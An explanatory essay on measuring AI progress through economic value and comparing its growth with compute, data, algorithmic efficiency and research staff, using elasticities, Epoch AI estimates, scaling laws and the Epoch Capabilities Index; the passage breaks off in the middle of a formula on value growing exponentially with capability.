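# Economic value as a measure of AI progress, and whether it keeps pace with compute and data

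## What is compared: economic value, compute and data

The economic value of AI is what the output of AI systems is worth to the people and firms that use it, whether or not they pay for it. Researchers mostly track AI progress through test scores, but some also ask how fast this value grows, and how its growth compares with growth in the computing power (compute), data and other resources that companies put into the systems. If value grows as fast as these inputs, each unit of input keeps yielding about as much value as before, but if value grows more slowly, companies need more and more input for each additional dollar of value. The comparison requires a measure of value, a measure of input and a rule for comparing the two, and the answer can depend on any of these.

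### From training data to a paid service

Most current AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text, images or other material. A text model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. After a very large number of repetitions, the weights hold patterns that also work on text outside the collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model on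 narrower sets of examples and reward it for good answers, a stage called post-training.

Training produces a file of weights, which earns nothing until someone runs the model. Running it is called inference, in which the network takes a question and computes an answer piece by piece. Companies sell inference through subscriptions to a chat application, or through a programming interface that receives requests from a customer's own software. They therefore need compute to train the model and again each time it is used. Training costs the same for a thousand users as for a billion, while inference costs rise with use. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so extra inference compute can produce better answers as well as more of them.

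### Why forecasters look beyond benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks, scored by how many a model completes. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but their scores have no natural unit. A rise from 40 to 80 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the model is twice as useful, and once a model scores 100 percent, the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

Benchmark scores can also mislead about the skill being tested. Many models may have trained on the questions used to test them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers neither track nor disclose this. The research group Epoch AI, in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), described "benchmaxxing", in which developers chase high scores while their models lag in the underlying abilities. A clean test also leaves out much of a real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*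 cites an AI agent whose code worked but needed a lot of human repair, including to its documentation and formatting, before a real project could use it.

Money at least has a unit, so two billion dollars of sales is twice one billion. Sales also reflect how useful buyers judged the product to be, since they spent their own money on it. In early 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed company claims to have reached AI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed economic growth as the real marker, according to TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment*.

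### Measures of output

Suppose a freelance translator pays $20 a month for an AI service. The translator would pay up to $100 rather than go without it, and now finishes in 30 hours work that used to take 40. The company that sells the service spends $12 of the $20 on rented computing.

The company's revenue is $20. Revenue leaves out the $80 of benefit the translator gets without paying for it, and everything people get from free versions.

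Value added is a producer's sales minus the goods and services it bought from others, here $8. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across the economy. Value added leaves out the same unpaid benefit, and it also depends on who owns the machines. If the company had bought its chips instead of renting them, the chips would count as investment and its value added would be higher, even though the service would be identical.

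Consumer surplus is the most users would pay for something minus what they do pay. For example, if a user would pay $100 for a service that costs $20, the surplus is $80. It leaves out what the seller earns. Accounts don't record it, so researchers have to ask people what they would pay or offer them choices.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) defines a productivity gain as a rise in output per unit of input. The translator's output per hour has risen by a third. That figure doesn't measure how many other translators work this way, or what the extra translations are worth once everyone can produce them.

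The gap between revenue and value is probably large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI firms' revenue to be only a small share of the value created. For innovation in general, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the business sector kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations over the postwar period, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. A small share doesn't distort a comparison of growth rates as long as it stays constant. If AI companies always kept 5 percent of the value, revenue and value would grow at the same rate. The comparison becomes less accurate when the share changes. For instance, if competition pushes prices down and users keep more of the benefit, revenue grows more slowly than value.

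### Measures of input

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Inference compute is the computing used to run the trained model for its users. Neither includes experimental compute, which researchers use for trial runs that never become products. This omission is substantial. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs.

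Researchers usually count data in tokens, the word fragments that a text model reads, but a token count doesn't measure quality. Jaime Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, asked how many tokens of Reddit posts would be worth a given number from Wikipedia articles. Research labour is just as hard to count, because published staff numbers include people who do other work, and a headcount doesn't reflect seniority or talent.

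Algorithmic progress has no unit of its own, so forecasters measure it by the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of last year's compute for the same result, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A model trained with twice the operations and three times the efficiency of an earlier model has six times its effective compute.

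Effective compute is calculated by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, doubted this because some of the most important innovations save more in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Effective compute therefore depends on a modelling assumption that a count of chips doesn't require.

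The choice of input matters because compute and data grow at different rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about fivefold for the training compute of the largest models and about 2.5-fold for training datasets.

### The elasticity

To compare the growth of value with the growth of an input, divide the later figure by the earlier one for each, then take logarithms:

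elasticity = ln(output ratio) / ln(input ratio)

If compute grows 4-fold in a hypothetical year and the value of the output grows 3-fold, the elasticity of value with respect to compute is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. Each 1 percent increase in compute then goes with an increase in value of roughly 0.79 percent. At an elasticity of 1, value would grow in proportion to compute. After five such years, compute has grown 1,024-fold and value 243-fold, so value per unit of compute has fallen to about a quarter of its starting level.

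The ratio uses logarithms because growth compounds. Dividing the percentage increases would give 0.67 for the full year (200 percent divided by 300 percent) but 0.73 for half a year at the same pace. The ratio of logarithms is 0.79 over any period.

### Physical quantities, money and effective compute

People who ask whether AI's value has matched its inputs may have quite different comparisons in mind.

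One comparison is between value and physical quantities such as operations, chips or tokens. This is an engineer's version of the question, which is whether each additional operation still comes with as much value as the one before.

Investors care more about how value compares with money spent than with the number of operations. Computing gets cheaper, so spending grows more slowly than the number of operations, and value can grow more slowly than operations while still keeping pace with spending.

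Economic value can also be compared with effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as more compute. This is the hardest standard to meet, because value must keep up with hardware and software progress multiplied together.

Suppose that in the hypothetical year the number of operations quadruples, the price of each operation falls by 30 percent, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Spending on compute then grows 2.8-fold and effective compute grows 12-fold.

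| Value, up 3-fold, compared with | Growth of the input | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 4-fold | 0.79 |
| Money spent on compute | 2.8-fold | 1.07 |
| Effective compute | 12-fold | 0.44 |

So in the same year, value grew more slowly than compute, slightly faster than the cost of compute, and much more slowly than effective compute. A similar spread appears in real data. According to *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper on the United States, spending on AI compute grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, raw computing capacity by over 200 percent, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000 percent. These are growth factors of more than 2.4, 3 and 21.

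In the money version, the elasticity measures how fast revenue grows relative to spending, but not whether revenue covers spending. A company that spends $10 billion and earns $2 billion, then triples both, has an elasticity of 1 even though its shortfall has grown from $8 billion to $24 billion.

### The residual

Value has more than one input, and forecasters often want to know how much of its growth each input accounts for. Whatever the measured inputs leave over is the residual:

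residual = ln(output ratio) − the sum, over the inputs, of elasticity × ln(input ratio)

The elasticities must be estimated from something other than the trend itself. The elasticity of 0.79 was calculated from the invented year, so applying it to that year leaves a residual of zero by construction. If an experiment instead found that the elasticity of value with respect to compute is 0.5, a 4-fold rise in compute would account for a doubling of value. Value tripled, so a factor of 1.5 would remain. That factor would include better algorithms, more data, more staff, better salesmanship and measurement error, and the arithmetic alone cannot separate them.

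Where no experiment exists, economists often estimate an input's elasticity from its share of total cost. The two are equal for a firm that buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its purpose and whose output doubles when all its inputs double. Cunningham and colleagues use this rule for research spending at AI companies. They concede that when firms do not optimise perfectly, the shares reflect what the firms believe about their inputs. This seems a real limitation in AI, where companies are buying chips for demand that has not yet appeared.

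*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with AI assistance on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. Its statistical model includes both an AI model's training compute and its release month. The paper counts improvement associated with release month, at a given amount of compute, as algorithmic progress.

### Why a ratio of trends is not a causal effect

Cunningham and colleagues use the textbook definition of an elasticity, which is the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in an input, "holding other inputs fixed". A trend over time combines changes in several inputs. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that compute, laboratory staff, data and investment all grow between one model and the next.

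Suppose the company also doubled its staff in the invented year. The same formula gives an elasticity with respect to staff of ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. The formula attributes all of the growth to each input, so if both elasticities were causal effects, the extra compute alone would have tripled value and the extra staff would have tripled it again. That would be a 9-fold rise, but value only tripled.

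Measuring every input would help only in part, because the inputs depend on each other. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works this out for the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In its model, experimental and training compute grow at similar rates, and the growth of task length per unit of growth in compute equals

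(effect of compute with algorithms held fixed) × (1 + λ/β)

Here λ is how strongly research effort speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly further discoveries become harder. Cunningham and colleagues put the corresponding return to research at about 1 in a rough calibration. At that value, the trend is twice the effect of compute alone. If value behaved like task length, the 0.79 of the invented year would fall to about 0.40 for a company that bought more training compute but had to keep using last year's algorithms.

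Economic value also drives compute. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips used to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop clearly already exists within individual AI companies. They add that investors, rather than customers, fund most of the labs' spending, so compute may rise this year because investors expect value to rise later. In either case, compute and value would move together even if extra compute did little to increase value.

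Under some conditions, a ratio of growth rates measures a fixed feature of the underlying relationship. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Their derivation holds exactly only on a balanced growth path, where efficiency improves at a constant rate, and even there the ratio gives a combination of two elasticities rather than either one. When growth speeds up or slows down from year to year, the ratio also changes and no longer corresponds to a fixed parameter.

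The ratio still describes whether value kept pace with compute between two dates, provided someone has measured both. But finding out what a company would gain by doubling its compute requires a comparison in which only compute, or only the model, varies.

### The question in AI forecasting since 2020

Forecasters wanted this comparison before there was much value to measure. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, drew up a research agenda with the Delphi technique, a survey in rounds in which experts see the pooled answers before they score them. Of 32 invited experts, 15 answered the opening questionnaire. Asked what to prioritise, they most often named topics that the organisers summed up as "the AI production function", meaning a detailed count of what goes into AI and a critical look at what comes out. (In economics, a production function is a rule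 that gives the output for every combination of inputs.)

In the scoring round, the experts rated the search for the most useful indicators at 4.10 out of 5 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility, both above the averages of 3.83 and 3.35. Only eight people scored that item, so the scores are rough. Its examples were compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance. The item treats these inputs and outputs as alternative measures of progress and does not cover how one changes with another. The experts gave lower scores, 3.42 for importance and 2.69 for feasibility, to settling whether forecasters should focus on the capabilities of AI systems or on their impact.

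In a January 2024 list of suggested projects, Sevilla asked how the inputs to AI development relate to productivity increases in specific economic tasks, such as those in O\*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks. A sub-question was how benchmark performance relates to economic productivity. Specific tasks are far easier to study than overall economic impact, because a researcher can time a person doing one task with and without a given model. Sevilla described the projects as ones an enterprising person might spend a day or two on, but acknowledged that many of them needed new concepts.

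In 2026, researchers still had not established how gains in AI capability translate into economic value. In August, Epoch AI expressed the hope that a further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, might translate into revenue. A month later, Cunningham and colleagues found "little direct evidence" on how much a given gain in capability raises GDP, and called for data linking the use of AI on particular tasks to the output of the firms using it.

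## How fast compute, data and other inputs have grown

Researchers know the growth of some inputs much better than others. Epoch AI's high estimate of the chips each leading developer uses is at most about three times its low estimate, but published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. Data has a clear growth rate only if one ignores its quality. Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI alone, so they share its methods and can't serve as independent checks on each other.

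### Training compute

Developers often keep the size of a training run secret, so researchers work it out from what the developers do publish. The usual formula, which appears in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The network performs about two operations per weight to predict a token, and the training algorithm uses about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a developer reveals its hardware instead, researchers can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run.

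Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend follows the top five models and amounts to a rise of about 10,000-fold. The 90 percent interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, which compounds over five years to a rise of between 1,024-fold and 7,776-fold. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, partly because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023.

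The recent part of the trend is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Post-training compute is also hard to include because developers publish little about it. The 5-fold rate therefore describes 2020 to early 2025 well, but it is less certain for the period since then, when AI companies earned most of their revenue.

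### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the stock of chips from sales. Its database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI measures the stock in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

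Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, triple the total a year earlier. Many were not yet running. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation, or about 12 million if it takes six months.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock of computing power will approach the same rate.

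Peak speed is a poor measure for some of the work that chips do. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, announced in *Our latest work* on 9 November 2026, accounts for both. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the value of AI output had tripled in that year, the elasticity of that value would be 1.15 with respect to raw capacity and 0.72 with respect to agent capacity.

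### Compute used by the largest developers

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of older and newer ones. Computing capacity therefore grew about 4-fold a year while power grew 3-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar figure.

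For the other developers, Epoch AI pieces together power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. Its September 2026 estimates for the end of 2025 were:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
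| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips to recommend posts and choose advertisements, and Google rents many out. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own cloud customers. Including them might raise the figure by about 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most.

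The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it would be a mistake to compare the revenue of a few AI companies with the growth of the global chip stock. Even a single company's total includes both research and inference. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024, so its inference compute grew faster than its total compute.

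A leading developer's compute can't grow faster than the world total forever. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two largest users start with 20 percent of world compute and increase their compute 4-fold a year while the total grows 3-fold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five, after which their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply.

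### Data

Training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year, from billions to trillions of data points, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People do not write new text nearly fast enough to match that growth. Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI has put the stock of high-quality training text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a developer training on 30 trillion tokens today would need the whole stock in two and a half years.

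Despite that projection, Epoch AI judged in a study for Google DeepMind that each possible bottleneck to growth it examined up to 2030, including data, could likely be overcome. *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises the study.

One of the two main ways developers get around the shortage of human text is synthetic data, which AI models generate. In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, as do most estimates for distilled models. These figures therefore omit part of the compute needed to produce the training data.

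The other way is to pay for data. Companies hire experts to write answers or grade a model's, and they buy training environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments. The model writes most of the text itself as it practises in an environment, so the number of tokens depends on how much compute the developer uses for attempts.

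Unfiltered web text, a doctor's corrections and attempts at a programming task have no common unit of measurement. If all three are counted in tokens, a developer that discards the worse half of its text appears to have halved its data, even if the model improves.

Changes in data quality affect any test of output against data. If value triples while the number of training tokens grows 2.5-fold, the elasticity is 1.20 and value has outgrown data. But if filtering also made the average token twice as useful, data grew 5-fold, the elasticity is 0.68 and value has fallen behind. An independent measure of quality would show which result is right, but the obvious measure is how much a model improves when it trains on the data, and using that gain in output to count the data would make the test circular. Spending on data avoids this problem, but companies don't publish a consistent series, and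 much of the web text in older datasets cost very little. For now, researchers can compare value with the number of tokens but not with a measure of data that accounts for quality.

### Algorithmic progress

Early estimates of algorithmic progress came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, halved every 16 months up to 2019 (cited in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, 2026). A later estimate, also based on the ImageNet image collection, put the halving time at nine months, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months.

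Ho and colleagues extended the method to language models. They fitted a statistical model in which prediction error depends on the number of weights, the number of training tokens and the date. As methods improve, each weight and token counts for more, and the two gains multiply. If weights counted 1.5 times as much each year and tokens 1.8 times as much, a developer would need 2.7 times less compute each year for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of 63 percent a year, close to the rate in the example.

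People usually round this to 3-fold a year, and several other calculations give similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the pre-training error of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling price of running openly available models at a given benchmark score, removes the part due to cheaper hardware, and also gets around 3-fold a year. That figure is for running models rather than training them, so it supports the general pace but doesn't confirm the training estimate.

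Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives higher estimates of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, compares models by capability score instead of prediction error. Epoch AI lists its main estimate as 6-fold a year, with alternatives of 10-fold and 20-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. It fits a line to the falling compute requirement for each level, then averages the slopes using subjective weights.

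Such lines often rest on a handful of models. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold (5¹²). The statistical models have a different weakness because they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any moment. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and offers a best guess of 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. After a data update, it also gives a much wider interval for the original 3-fold estimate, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

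It is also uncertain what these estimates measure. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of network at several sizes. The old kind, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries a running memory. The Transformer, which underlies current language models, relates all parts of a passage to each other directly. The modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. When the team extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

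*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 into two parts. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed 2,700-fold, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold, or 9 percent a year. The exact split is uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusion concerns models of about 10²³. Still, a long series of small inventions, each useful at any scale, seems unlikely to explain the measured pace.

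Comparisons between value and effective compute depend on which growth estimates are used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10-fold growth in effective compute a year. Epoch AI's figures of 5-fold for training compute and 10-fold for software give 50-fold growth. If value tripled each year, its elasticity with respect to effective compute would be 0.48 with 10-fold growth and 0.28 with 50-fold growth.

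Both products may count some growth twice. If a method saves more compute in larger models, part of the gain appears only because companies bought more chips, which the calculation already includes. Epoch AI also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, so anyone who lists effective compute and data quality as separate inputs may be counting the same improvement twice.

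### Research staff

Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about as fast as the number of tokens. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff grew 2-fold to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites one estimate of nearly 2-fold, based on OpenAI, and another of about 2.4-fold since the release of ChatGPT.

These headcounts mix researchers with other employees, and they also leave out a new source of research labour, coding agents. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the use of these agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

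### Benchmark performance compared with inputs

Several studies have compared these inputs with benchmark results rather than with economic value. In 2022, when training runs were much smaller, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson gathered data on 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 for *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They related each model's improvement over the baseline that researchers in the field were trying to beat to the compute used and the skill of the team. To measure skill, they trained a neural network to predict how often other researchers would cite the team members' work, based on the members' records.

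Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the study used the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which has no ceiling. In the pooled results, with team skill held fixed, 1 percent more compute went with an improvement 0.15 to 0.18 percent larger (an elasticity of 0.15 to 0.18), so doubling the compute went with an improvement 11 to 13 percent larger. The elasticity was about 0.25 for finding objects in a picture and 0.11 to 0.14 for classifying whole pictures.

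These numbers depend on the conversion. Suppose accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent. The share of right answers has grown by a factor of 1.125, the error rate has halved, and the ratio of right to wrong answers has grown from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. Each of these descriptions of the same improvement would give a different elasticity. Besiroglu and colleagues chose the ratio partly because it fits the known relation between compute and error, but a system with a ratio of 9 on the benchmark is not necessarily worth 2.25 times as much as one with a ratio of 4.

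Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, took a longer view and included papers, patents and an index of their own built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. They used a standard production function:

output = A × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Here A is the residual. The exponents are elasticities, which the pair took from the American research industry, where about 80 percent of value added goes to employees. They did not fit them to AI results. Available computing power doubled roughly every two years. With an elasticity of 0.2, that alone would double output every ten years, which is about how fast the number of papers and patents grew over the long run.

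The benchmark measures grew much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose. Their compute series covers the whole American economy, and Nvidia's revenue climbed from 3 percent of the country's investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If compute for AI doubled every six months, as it did for prominent models in that period, an elasticity of 0.2 would produce a doubling every two and a half years. That fits the benchmark measures well, but the test is loose because Douglas and Verstyuk assumed the elasticity, estimated A from the same output data, and counted all American computer scientists and systems analysts as AI researchers. Their index also rises whenever someone introduces a new benchmark, so it partly measures how many benchmarks researchers create.

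For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and each model has a single capability, which becomes its ECI. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 percent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the formula can link an easy benchmark from 2021 to a hard one from 2026. The best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has followed its 5-fold trend.

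Epoch AI set the zero of the scale and the size of a point by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The data don't determine either choice, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. The predicted scores stay the same if one adds 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if one doubles them all and halves the slopes. A gain of 14 points on a score of 150 is 9 percent, but that percentage depends on where the zero was set, so it doesn't show that progress is far slower than compute.

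An elasticity requires a ratio of outputs, and a ratio depends on where zero is. Temperature in Celsius has the same problem, because 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. One could instead turn ECI points into a quantity with a true zero, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Here is the same year of progress under three conventions, with compute up 5-fold:

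| How one reads a gain of 14 points | Growth of "capability" | Elasticity with respect to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Published scale, from 150 to 164 | 1.09-fold | 0.06 |
| Every score lowered by 100, from 50 to 64 | 1.28-fold | 0.15 |
| Each 5 points counted as a doubling | 7-fold | 1.2 |

The rows all describe the same models. The third row at least uses hours, which have a natural zero, but a model that can complete a task twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much to its users.

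The index can still show changes in pace. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This comparison doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but it assumes that a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional ECI point has raised the productivity of AI research by around 9 percent since coding agents came into use. One could express economic value in the same way, as the percentage increase in revenue or in workers' output that goes with each additional point. It would then no longer matter where the index sets its zero.

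## Why value might grow slower or faster than its inputs

AI models improve predictably as developers add compute, but each improvement takes much more compute than the last. Value can still keep pace with compute if users gain enough from each improvement, but that gain is much harder to predict than the improvement.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, for how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. Researchers usually measure the error by the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. The simplest scaling law is a power law:

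loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. If halving the loss takes 100 times the compute, halving it again takes 10,000 times the original amount.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the fall in loss is a poor return on the added compute. In the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the exponent α was about 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew that steeply. Ord added that better algorithms don't change this, because they divide the compute needed for any given loss by a constant, and the next halving still takes the same multiple. This part of the argument is weaker, since the Transformer's advantage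 over the LSTM grew with scale in the experiments that compared them.

Part of the million-fold figure also reflects the unpredictability of text. Even a perfect model can't know for certain how a sentence will continue, so some loss always remains. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling law treats this remaining loss as a fixed floor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this law that halving the loss above the floor still takes about 90 times the compute.

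*How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) extended the argument to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord attributes most of the gains to models reasoning at greater length, so the developer pays for the training and then for extra inference compute every time someone asks a question.

### What a lower error rate is worth

Ord accepted that financial returns might rise much faster than technical measures of quality. One reason is that small errors add up over a long job. Suppose a job has n steps, the model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole job. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest job the model can finish half the time is

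n ≈ 0.69 / ε

If errors are independent, a model with a 1 percent error rate per step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.5 percent, the figure is about 138 steps, so raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of job the model can do at that success rate. Fogelson and colleagues use similar theoretical work, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), to explain how task length can keep growing while accuracy levels off.

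This alone wouldn't make task length keep pace with compute. If error falls in proportion to loss, doubling the length takes 90 times the compute, an elasticity of 0.15. Even 50-fold annual growth in effective compute would then lengthen tasks only 1.8-fold a year, whereas the recent rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to tasks lengthening roughly 7-fold a year. The gap probably exists because models now learn in post-training to notice and fix their mistakes, which a calculation that treats steps as independent leaves out.

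The value of a lower error rate also depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants each piece to be right, so a better model adds little once nearly every piece is right. The other hands over the longest job the model can manage and keeps benefiting from each improvement. Chess is an extreme case of the first kind. A program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger one adds no value for someone who only wants to beat people.

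When users need only a fixed standard, cheap models eventually reach it too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even developers whose compute grows exponentially faster than others' will end up with little advantage, as measured by loss. Users would still benefit, but the leading developer could no longer charge much extra. Contests are an exception, because a slightly better model can win the entire contract.

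### When value grows exponentially with capability

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more optimistic argument in February 2025. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Altman also claimed that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", and so saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. OpenAI depends on such investment, and Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, object that the claim about value doesn't seem well-defined. A milder version, in which value grows exponentially with capability, is easy to define:

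K = a + b ln C

V = v × e^(cK)

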